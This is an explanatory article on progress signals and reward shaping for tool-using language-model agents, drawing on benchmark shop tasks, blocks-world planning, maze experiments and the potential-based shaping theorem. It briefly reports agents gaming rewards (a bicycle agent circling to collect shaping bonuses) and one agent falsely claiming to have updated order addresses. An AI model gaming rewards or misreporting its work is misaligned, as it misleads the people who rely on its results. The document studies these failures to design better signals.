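# Progress signals for agents: when looking closer to the goal is not being closer

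## What a progress signal is and what it should track

A progress signal is a number that estimates, while a task is still under way, how close an agent is to its goal. Much current work concerns language models that use tools to search websites, edit files or change database records, and a single job can take dozens of steps. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The most dependable reward is a verdict on the finished job, which comes only at the end. Progress signals provide feedback before then, but they can rise when the agent is no closer to the goal, and sometimes when the goal has just become unreachable.

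### One order, two changes

A customer of an online shop wants to change an order that the warehouse has not yet processed, replacing a blue Bluetooth speaker with a green one and sending the parcel to a different address. The task comes from τ²-Bench, a suite of simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent talks with a customer and calls tools that read and write the shop's database. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a paper on imitating real customers in such tests, includes excerpts from two attempts at this kind of request.

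In one attempt, the agent changed the speaker first and reported a refund of $3.76. When the customer then asked to change the address, the agent replied that the order now had the status "pending (item modified)", which generally ruled out further changes, and passed the conversation to a human. In the other attempt, the agent changed the address first and then asked whether to go ahead with the speaker. The customer, played by a language model, said yes but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could change the speaker.

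Both attempts failed, so a pass-or-fail score gives each a zero. But the agent that began with the speaker ruined the job by the order it chose, while the agent that began with the address made no mistakes and was one action short of success.

That zero teaches very little. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the average of the group:

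advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with this method. When every attempt in the group fails, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to that round of training. When some attempts succeed, a failed attempt that made half of the required changes gets the same penalty as one that made none. Because the method applies one number to the whole attempt, the turn that changed the address gets as much credit as the turn that looked up an order number.

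Longer tasks make this worse. If a task has n parts and the agent gets each part right with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, it completes the task with probability 0.8ⁿ. That is about 1 time in 9 for ten parts, 1 in 87 for twenty and 1 in 7,500 for forty. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also argues that successes become exponentially rare as the task grows, and that a run that solves dozens of subproblems before failing on the final stretch still gets no reward.

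Testers have a similar problem. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle customer calls by voice, describes a failed task in which the agent made one of the four required database changes. The agent received the same score it would have received for hanging up immediately.

### States, policies and value

A few terms from reinforcement learning make "closer to the goal" precise. A *state* s is the situation at one moment. In the shop, it is the contents of the database and everything the agent and customer have told each other so far. The agent usually observes only part of the state. For instance, it learns an order's status only by looking it up. An *action* a is what the agent does next, such as sending a message or calling a tool. A *trajectory* is the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the last state. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s)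 is the probability that it takes action a in state s. For a language-model agent, the policy is in effect the model itself. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to judge the steps of such agents, treats the whole interaction history as the state for simplicity.

The *outcome reward* R is given only at the end and covers the whole task, usually as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success N steps away counts as γᴺ, where the *discount factor* γ is above 0 and at most 1. A later success therefore counts for less than an earlier one unless γ = 1.

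The *value* of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the average of γᴺR over the trajectories that policy would produce from s. With γ = 1, this is the agent's chance of success from s. The *optimal value function* V*(s) is the highest value any policy could achieve from s, so it depends only on the task. If an agent cannot pick out the right green speaker, its V^π on that order is low even though V* is as high as it could be.

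### Real and apparent progress

Let d(s) be the *steps to go*, the smallest number of steps that still separate state s from the goal. Where every action has a certain result, the best policy needs exactly d(s) steps, so

V*(s) = γ^d(s)

and for any γ below 1 a fall in d means a rise in V*. A *dead end*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, has an infinite d and a V* of zero.

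A step is *real progress* if it lowers the number of steps to go or, where results are uncertain, if it raises V*. A step is *apparent progress* if it raises the signal without doing either.

Suppose the agent in the shop has verified the customer's identity and looked up everything it needs, so only the two changes remain. The signal is the fraction of two checks that the order passes: whether the speaker is green and whether the address is the new one. The numbers below use γ = 0.9.

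| Situation | Share of checks passed | Steps to go | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change made | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Address changed, speaker still blue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Speaker changed, old address, order closed to changes | 0.5 | infinite | 0 |
| Speaker changed, old address, address still open | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both changes made | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table has two rows for the speaker-first route because the shop's rules differ between versions of the test. Under the rule in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), the items on an order can be changed only once, and after that nobody can modify or cancel the order. Under the retail policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), changing the items rules out further changes to the items and payment method, but the address can still be changed. The same tool call on the same order therefore makes the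 task impossible to complete in one shop and is sound progress in the other, yet the signal rises from 0 to 0.5 in both. The order's contents are the same in both shops, and only the changes allowed next differ.

Uncertainty complicates the definitions a little. With γ = 1, V* is the best achievable chance of success, and no action can raise it on average, because V* already assumes the best action. A bad action lowers it. It rises only when something uncertain turns out well, such as when the agent finds that the green speaker is in stock or that the warehouse has not yet started on the order. An action can also reduce the steps to go while lowering V*. For example, typing in an address from the customer's vague recollection saves a look-up but makes a wrong delivery more likely. In such cases, progress has to be judged by the chance of success.

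Some researchers instead use "progress" to mean how much of a task an agent has already accomplished. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, use a pretrained model to estimate this and distinguish it from value, which concerns the future. They note that two situations can show similar realised progress but have substantially different prospects. In the closed order with the green speaker, for example, half the work is done but there is no chance of finishing. Measuring past accomplishment may well be right for recording how far an agent got, but it is risky for choosing or rewarding the next step, because that step matters only through what it leaves possible.

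Designers of progress signals rarely have access to d or V*. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) states that progress has no objective ground truth in tasks judged only by their outcome. Simulated worlds are an exception. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Zhao and colleagues could use the remaining length of an expert plan as a stand-in for progress. On a live website, nobody can list all the routes to the goal or find the shortest. Designers therefore have to approximate something they cannot look up, and an error may go unnoticed for a long time. An agent's own log can record many improvements while the measured result gets worse, a pattern that *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) calls the "progress mirage".

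### Where the number comes from

Designers have three main sources for a progress signal. The simplest is similarity to the goal. A program turns descriptions of the current state and the goal into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out alike for similar items. It then compares the two lists, commonly by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This needs no knowledge of the task beyond the two descriptions, but it also doesn't account for which states can follow which. An order with a green speaker resembles the requested order more than one with a blue speaker does, whether or not the address can still be changed.

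Checkpoints need more work because somebody has to write conditions that a program can test. After every turn, Ma and colleagues run all the checks that decide success at the end and take the fraction passed as progress. This fraction measures exactly what share of the final conditions currently hold, and it can fall when a mistaken change undoes one of them. But it doesn't change when the agent looks something up, even if the task can't go on without that look-up, and the table above shows that it can rise as the agent heads into a dead end.

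The remaining source is a learned estimate, in which a model trained on earlier trajectories predicts how far along the agent is or how likely it is to succeed. One example is process reward models, which score single steps and not only final results. Another is the critic in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which outputs a continuous progress value for web tasks that otherwise end only in success or failure. This value serves as a potential, a score for each state, and the change in score from one step to the next becomes an extra reward. A learned estimate could in principle score the closed order as hopeless if the training data contained enough orders closed by an early change of items. It could also miss the pattern completely, and unlike a checkpoint, it has no rule that people can read to check it.

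### False positives and false negatives

Any of these signals can be wrong about what the agent has done. A *false positive reward* is given for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction or subgoal, while a *false negative* gives no reward, or a penalty, for behaviour that does.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), in which a language model writes practice tasks and the code that checks them, includes a false positive from the same kind of shop. The generated check tests only whether the order's status is "pending (item modified)", so an agent that swaps in the wrong item passes. In the failed call in *τ-Voice*, the agent had changed the address in the customer's profile but claimed to have changed the addresses on the orders as well. A signal based on that claim would also have produced a false positive, rewarding changes that never happened. The banking tasks in Sierra's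 *τ³-Bench*, the newest version of the benchmark family, avoid this by grading the updates in the database, regardless of how convincing the conversation sounds.

Checks on the database are only as accurate as the answer key. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks of the original τ-bench keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops the others for faults such as wrong passenger details in the key, or keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's written policy forbids it to cancel. A key that requires a forbidden cancellation gives a zero to an agent that follows the policy and refuses, which is a false negative, and full marks to an agent that breaks the policy, which is a false positive.

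An agent can appear closer to its goal without any check giving a false positive. In the closed order, the check correctly reports that the speaker is green. The mistake is adding up correct checks and treating the total as a measure of closeness to the goal. Better checks would therefore fix the wrong-item case but not the closed order.

### What an error costs in each use

People use progress signals as training rewards, search guides and evaluation scores. One signal can serve several of these purposes. Xi and colleagues, for example, use their model both to steer agents and to train them. The same error in a signal causes different problems in each use.

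In training, it reinforces the wrong behaviour. Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 0.5 for every newly passed check, on top of the outcome reward. Under the strict shop rule, changing the speaker first earns 0.5, the same as changing the address first. As long as the agent sometimes completes the job, the outcome reward still favours changing the address first. But in a batch with no successes, an attempt that changes the speaker first and one that stops after changing the address earn the same total, so training strengthens both habits relative to doing nothing. These habits are stored in the model's parameters, so the agent carries them over to other orders and other shops, even after the developer has switched the signal off.

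In search, the agent considers several possible next steps and uses the signal to choose which to pursue. Xi and colleagues use beam search, in which the agent proposes several candidate actions at each retained point, the trained model scores them all, and only the best few are kept for the next round. A misleading score can drop the branch that leads to the goal or keep one that leads nowhere. The model's parameters don't change, so the damage is limited to that task. How serious it is depends on whether the agent can go back. In a simulator that allows rewinding, a search can try the speaker first, find the address closed and return to the earlier state, but in a live shop under the strict rule, the agent can't undo the change of items.

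In evaluation, a misleading progress signal harms the people who rely on the scores, not the agents. Suppose agent A always changes the speaker first under the strict rule. It passes one of the two checks every time, averaging 0.5, but never completes an order. Agent B completes 40 percent of its orders and gets stuck at the identity check in the rest, with nothing changed, for an average of 0.4. Partial credit ranks A above B, so a shop that chooses by that ranking gets the agent that never completes an order.

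## Tasks in which the right step looks like a step backwards

In the online shop, the wrong first change raised the signal exactly as much as the right one. In some other tasks, the step that brings the agent closer to the goal leaves the signal unchanged or lowers it, while a worse step raises it.

This can happen with any signal that compares the current state with the goal, whether it counts conditions or compares embeddings. The signal stops matching the number of steps left when completing one part of the goal blocks another or uses up something another part needs. The agent then has to undo finished work or do work that doesn't show up in the comparison. If it could complete each part with a single action, in any order and without disturbing the rest, the signal would be exact, so three missing parts would mean three steps left.

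An agent that always takes the step with the highest progress signal makes a mistake whenever a step that doesn't reduce the number of steps remaining scores higher than every step that does. This can happen with only three toy blocks.

### The Sussman anomaly

The example is called the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. In each step, the agent can move one uncovered block onto the table or onto another uncovered block. The progress signal is the share of the two goal conditions that are met.

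The shortest solution is to move C onto the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. At the start, the agent has three possible moves.

| First move | Share of conditions met | Steps to go |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting position) | 0 | 3 |
| B onto C | 1/2 | 4 |
| C onto the table | 0 | 2 |
| C onto B | 0 | 3 |

Putting B on C satisfies half of the goal, but A now lies under two blocks and still has to move. The agent has to take B off, take C off, put B back on C and then put A on B. Moving C to the table is the only first move that helps, but it leaves the signal at zero. A shaping reward for each newly met condition would therefore reinforce the wrong first move.

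The agent can also go wrong on the second move. With all three blocks on the table, it can raise the signal to 1/2 by putting B on C, which leaves one step to go, or by putting A on B, which leaves three because B can't move with A on top of it.

Three blocks can form thirteen arrangements. In four of them, exactly one of the two goal conditions holds, and in three of those four the agent has to break that condition before it can reach the goal. The four arrangements are on average 3 steps from the goal, the same as the eight in which neither condition holds.

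Adding more checks to the signal helps only partly. Suppose it also tests whether C is on the table and whether A is uncovered, both true in the finished tower. Moving C to the table then scores 2/4 and putting B on C scores 1/4, so the signal ranks the right first move higher. But at the second move, putting A on B and putting B on C both score 3/4.

Early planning programs worked on one condition at a time and had trouble whichever one they started with. The lecture notes *BLOCKS WORLD* describe a solution that interleaves work on the two conditions. The program begins on "A on B" by clearing A, then puts B on C, then finishes "A on B".

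### The crossing that brings two people back

People have a similar difficulty. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. Most return trips bring one person back, but the sixth crossing has to bring back two, which cuts the number of people on the far bank from four to two. The only other legal move is to undo the fifth crossing.

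Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, a review of psychological research, reports that people are very reluctant to follow paths that temporarily lead to states less like the goal. This is a general finding, not a measure of hesitation at this particular crossing. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* cites a study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, in which patients with prefrontal lobe damage had particular trouble with moves that seem to lead away from the goal.

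Anderson also considers the habit sensible, arguing that moving towards the goal solves most problems. How often this works depends on the tasks, and researchers in automated planning have examined many of them.

### Local minima, benches and dead ends

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Many planners use a heuristic h, which estimates the number of steps still needed. Lower values of h are better, whereas higher values of a progress signal are better. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2005), Hoffmann analysed 30 standard test domains, using terms adapted from *When Gravity Fails* (1997) by Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz.

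| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plateau | A connected group of states with the same h |
| Exit | A state from which one step leads to a lower h |
| Bench | A plateau from which the agent can reach an exit while h stays the same |
| Local minimum | A plateau short of the goal from which the agent cannot reach an exit without h rising first |
| Exit distance | The fewest steps from a state to an exit with the same h, even if h rises on the way |
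| Recognised dead end | The goal is out of reach and h is infinite |
| Unrecognised dead end | The goal is out of reach but h is finite |

If h is the number of unmet conditions, the tower with B on C on A is a local minimum consisting of a single state. Its exit distance is 3, because the agent has to take off B, take off C and put B back on C before it is again at one unmet condition, this time with the goal one step away. The closed order in the shop is an unrecognised dead end, because the agent can no longer reach the goal but h is 1, as if one step remained.

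Frank and colleagues studied logic problems in which a program has to set 100 true-or-false variables so that several hundred conditions all hold. Their h was also the number of unmet conditions. They ran a greedy search until only one condition was unmet, then mapped the plateau it had reached. About 85 percent of these plateaus were local minima, which the search could leave only by increasing the number of unmet conditions, even though a state that meets 429 of 430 conditions scores 99.8 percent. The proportion of local minima was lower when more conditions remained unmet.

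Most of the traps were small. In the problems with 430 conditions, the median local minimum contained 48 states, but 35 of the 900 contained more than 1,000. An exhaustive search from inside a trap would usually find a way out quickly, but would occasionally take a very long time. These figures describe the places where one greedy algorithm tends to end up, and those places are also the relevant ones for anyone who plans to follow the signal greedily.

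### What makes a planning domain easy

Hoffmann analysed h⁺, a better-informed heuristic than a count of unmet conditions. In these domains, each action makes some facts true and others false, and the facts it makes false form its delete list. h⁺ is the length of the shortest plan in a version of the task where all delete lists are empty, so nothing true ever becomes false. Practical planners approximate h⁺ because computing it exactly can take too long.

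In the Sussman anomaly, h⁺ starts at 3. Moving C onto the table lowers it to 2, but moving B onto C leaves it at 3 because A must still be uncovered, even in the relaxed problem. Choosing the move with the lowest h⁺ therefore gives the correct first step, whereas choosing by the share of goal conditions met wrongly puts B onto C first.

But h⁺ doesn't account for problems caused by an action making a fact false. In an example of Hoffmann's, B stands on A, a robot arm is holding C, and the goal is to have B on the table with C on B. The arm has to put C down first, which reduces the remaining steps from 5 to 4 but raises h⁺ from 3 to 4. Stacking C on B straight away leaves h⁺ at 3 but raises the remaining steps to 6. In the imaginary version, B stays free to move even with C on top of it.

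Under h⁺, 24 of the 30 domains have no unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of those 24, the exit distance from local minima stays within a fixed limit however large the problem grows, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima at all. In 12 of the 17, the exit distance from benches has a fixed limit too. The planner FF repeatedly searches outwards from its current state until it finds a state with a lower h, then moves there. In these 12 domains, the easiest of the 30, each search stays short, so with exact h⁺ values the total effort grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. FF excelled in 11 of them.

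Many of the easy domains involve transport, such as delivering packages by truck and plane, ferrying cars or running a lift. They are easy for two reasons. First, a good imaginary plan has to include whatever a good real plan must do next, such as loading a package. Second, the agent can usually reverse an action, or will never need what the action took away.

The Tower of Hanoi has no local minima but enormous benches. Its h⁺ equals the number of discs not yet in their final position, so a wrong move never scores better than a right one, but the value stays the same for very long stretches. With ten discs on the starting peg, it first drops on move 512.

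In the blocks domain with a robot arm, exit distances from local minima have no upper limit. To rebuild a stack of n blocks in the same order on top of another block, the agent must first take the whole stack apart, and h⁺ rises as it does so. Hoffmann found no local minima in the version without an arm, where blocks move directly from place to place. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how a designer describes the actions.

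Six domains have unrecognised dead ends. In one of them, Mystery, trucks burn fuel that nobody can replace. A truck may have fuel for one more trip when the job needs two, but h⁺ remains finite because it leaves out losses still to come, and the imaginary plan can burn the same fuel twice. It includes losses that have already happened, so it is infinite for the closed order, which no action can reopen to changes.

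Hoffmann also considered the plain count of unmet goals, which is equivalent to the share of checks passed. The 12 easy domains have fixed limits for this count too, but the limits are larger. In the package domain, delivering one more package can take 12 steps, while with h⁺ FF needs to look at most 2 steps ahead. With ten possible actions at every step, there are a trillion sequences of 12 steps and only a hundred of 2. Hoffmann treats it as a coincidence that both measures have fixed limits in the same domains. When the task is only to find a path through a network, h⁺ gives the exact distance, while the count of unmet goals doesn't change until the agent arrives.

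These results partly support Anderson's view that moving towards the goal usually works. It holds for 12 of these 30 domains if the agent has a heuristic as good as h⁺. With a cruder signal, the agent has to look ahead much more, even in those 12.

### A maze that punishes the detour

Planners search through states, but the same problem arises when a signal guides the search for a good agent. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their algorithm kept a population of 250 networks and bred new ones from those with the highest scores. The score, or fitness, depended on where the robot stood when its time ran out:

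f = b − d_g

Here d_g is the distance from the robot to the goal, ignoring walls, and the constant b keeps the score positive. A robot stuck in a dead end beside the goal therefore scores higher than one halfway along the detour that leads there, so evolution selects the stuck robot to reproduce.

They compared this with *novelty search*, which replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual the robot's end point is:

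ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The sum runs over the k nearest end points μᵢ, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had ended somewhere new. The formula does not include the goal, which the experimenters used only to check whether a robot had arrived. As a control, they gave robots random scores.

| Maze | Runs solved by distance | Runs solved by novelty | Runs solved by random scores |
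|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, search guided by distance worked but was slower, averaging 56,334 trials against 18,274 for novelty. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through regions with much lower fitness, and distance did no better than random scores. (A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes for distance instead of 3, which doesn't affect this comparison.) Velez and Clune had similar trouble with the same maze in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014). They needed 306 distance-guided runs to collect 50 successful robots, although each run could last 500,000 trials, twice the original limit.

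Goals can still be useful guides. Distance to the goal along the corridors would at least have ranked the detour above the dead end, but measuring that distance requires a map of the maze.

Novelty search also has limits. When two of the maze's outer walls were removed, robots could wander into empty space and end somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 successes when robots were rewarded for their distance to the goal. Open-ended computer work may resemble the open maze more than the walled one, since an agent can always write a file that nobody has written before.

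The success of novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. Describing a robot by its end point suits a task whose goal is a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance to the goal, robots in quite different corridors counted as alike, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. They add that novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, and suggest refining its best results with a search that uses an ordinary objective.

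Velez and Clune tested the objection that novelty search is little more than random search. They took robots that had solved one maze under novelty search and moved them into a larger, unfamiliar maze, where they explored significantly more than robots with random networks. The robots had evidently learned something general about getting around. But robots that had solved the first maze under the distance score explored the new one about equally well, so the advantage of novelty search was that it produced such robots more often.

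### Splitting the objective

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, replied that a search can keep its objective if it stops adding all the rewards into one total. In their version of the deceptive maze, the robot earns a reward at each moment for the distance it has just moved towards the goal. The sum of these rewards over a whole run is the overall reduction in distance, which is the same misleading score as before. Boldi and colleagues instead divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and kept a separate sum of rewards for each region.

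The algorithm chooses a parent for the next generation by first putting the regions in random order. It keeps only the robots with the best score in the first region, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one robot is left or the regions run out. It uses a new random order for each choice. A robot that handles one stretch of the detour well can therefore become a parent when that region comes early in the order, even if its total score is poor.

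The search never found a robot that reached the goal when it used the single total, but it did with every one of the splits. Splitting the run by time instead of place worked about as well, so the method doesn't need a clever division of the maze. The split objectives also beat MAP-Elites, a relative of novelty search that stores the best robot found for each end position, though Boldi and colleagues did not run novelty search itself. The choice of split mattered much more when the aim was to fill the maze with varied, energy-saving robots rather than to reach one spot.

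They found a similar advantage on the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. A tour of 63 squares scores almost as high as a complete tour, but the complete tour may be quite different, so improving the shorter one may not produce it. Splitting the board into 16 or 64 parts produced longer tours than MAP-Elites did.

Splitting a goal into parts can help a population of robots in a maze, even though following the parts of the goal causes trouble in the Sussman anomaly. The population can include some robots that are good at one stretch of the maze and others that are good at another, but the agent with the blocks has only one tower, and putting B on C commits it to that arrangement. Novelty search and split objectives both work by keeping candidates that a single total score would discard.

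## Turning closeness to the goal into reward

A progress signal can be accurate at every step and still teach the wrong behaviour, depending on how the developer turns it into reward. The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward whenever it headed for the goal and no penalty when it headed elsewhere. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

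The bicycle did get closer to the goal on part of every circle, and the agent received a reward for that part. The agent received no penalty for riding away again.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. An agent that takes two steps towards the goal and two steps back therefore gains 2 in total, despite ending where it started. The alternative is to give each position a score (0, 3, 6 and so on towards the goal) and replace the bonus with the change in that score. Steps back then cancel the reward for steps forward, and the same four steps lose 4.

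| Step | Cost | Bonus for direction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Towards the goal | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Lap total, cost included | | +2 | −4 |

With the bonus, each lap gains 2. Without a discount or time limit, the rider always does better by adding another lap before heading for the goal. If the shaping reward is the change in score instead, the four rewards cancel out and each lap loses 4, as it would without shaping.

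### Paying for the change in potential

The general version gives every state a potential Φ(s), which could be the negative of the distance to the goal or the share of checks passed. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the developer adds a shaping reward to the ordinary one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes the gain and loss in reward cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to γΦ(s′) as well.

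Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever function the developer chooses for Φ. They also proved that any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task.

The proof is short. Let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let r be the reward for that one step. Q\* satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the next reward and everything after it:

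Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of any fixed policy in state s, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

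The ideal potential is V\*, the best achievable value from each state. In the online shop with γ = 1, V\* is 1 for the untouched order, 1 for the order with only the address changed, and 0 for the closed order. Changing the address first therefore earns a shaping reward of 0, while changing the speaker first under the strict rule closes the order and earns −1. The agent is penalized as soon as it makes the mistake. If the potential were the share of checks passed, both changes would earn the same reward.

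Developers don't have V\*, but they can approximate it. Klassen describes two grid worlds from the experiments of Ng and colleagues. In one, each step costs 1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, otherwise going in a random direction. The potential there is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, with a minus sign. In the other, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, which makes five subgoals. With n subgoals done and a rough estimate t of the steps to the final goal, the potential is

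Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

This turns a count of checkpoints into an estimate of the remaining cost. The 0.5 places the agent halfway to its next subgoal.

### What is left over at the end

Cancellation can fail at the very end of an episode, when the agent has received the potential of the last state and never gives it back. Over N steps from s₀ to s_N, every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving

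shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent starts in a state with potential 0 and chooses between two endings. The figures below use γ = 0.9.

| Ending | Original reward | Potential | Shaped return | Shaped return with final potential 0 |
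|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

Here, shaping reverses the choice for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops fixes this. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but that isn't enough, because the misleading difference in potential can occur one step before the end. The same applies to time limits. If a developer stops an attempt after 50 steps, the fiftieth state must have a potential of zero in that attempt, though it can keep its usual potential in others.

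A developer who forgets to set the final potential to zero can end up training the agent toward the closed order again. Suppose the potential is the share of checks passed and γ = 1. One agent always changes the speaker first under the strict rule and ends with one check passed. Another completes 20 percent of its orders and leaves the rest untouched. Without the final zero, the first agent averages 0.5. The second averages 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4, because each completed order earns 1 for success and 1 from the potential. With the final zero, both agents lose what they gained from the potential when the conversation ends, so the first averages 0 and the second 0.2.

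GRPO, a group-based method for training language models, gives one number to each whole attempt, and all attempts in a group start from the same state. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the shaping formula adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt in the group, so it has no effect once the group's average is subtracted. Correct shaping can therefore help only if the training algorithm also gives credit to single steps.

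*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a trained model's score for written reasoning as the potential, and sets the potential to zero for the question but not for the finished response. The shaping rewards over the response then add up to the score of the finished reasoning, so the sentences in between don't need to be scored. But that score is the leftover term in Grześ's formula, and it is harmless only if it doesn't change which response ranks best.

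### Why a bad potential can slow learning

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long an agent takes to find it. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) acknowledge in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. The reason is clear from the equivalence Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

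Wiewiora compares two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and after each step moves one entry part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The first agent receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both agents go through the same experiences, each update changes their tables by the same amount, because the γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that the first agent receives as reward enters the second agent's updates through its starting values. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two agents also behave alike.

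A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses about value. Experience can correct them only in states that the agent visits, and the guesses influence which states those are. Suppose every reward before the goal is 0, γ is 0.9 and all entries start at −1. Trying any action, even a useless one, moves its entry towards 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The action then looks better than the untried ones at −1, so the agent repeats it. If all entries start at 1, a useless action's entry drops towards 0.9 and the agent tries something else. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, on such tasks, the time to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and actions have deterministic results.

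Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V\* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on the shortest route after 100,000 training steps. Starting values at or very near zero worked much better.

Their repair adds a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state to offset the mismatch between the starting values and the usual reward per step. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried three starting values, and for each one only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The constant can also cause problems because the potential of terminal states has to stay at zero. In a version where each step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant gave the other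 states large negative potentials. Ending an episode for any reason, including running out of time, then gave a large reward, and in some runs the agent got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode.

Discounting can also turn small gains into penalties. With a positive potential, F is negative whenever the gain is smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9, a rise in potential from 0.5 to 0.55 gives F = 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005. An agent that makes slow progress through a long task may get a slightly negative reward for each correct step. These penalties don't change the optimal policy, but they discourage correct steps early in training.

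### Letting the estimate shorten the task

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, identified another reason why shaping may not speed up learning. With V\* as the potential, an agent could choose well by looking one step ahead, but the training algorithm still tries to work out consequences over the full length of the task. Their method shortens that length. It takes a heuristic h(s), a guess at V\*, and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent with

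reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), discount factor = λγ

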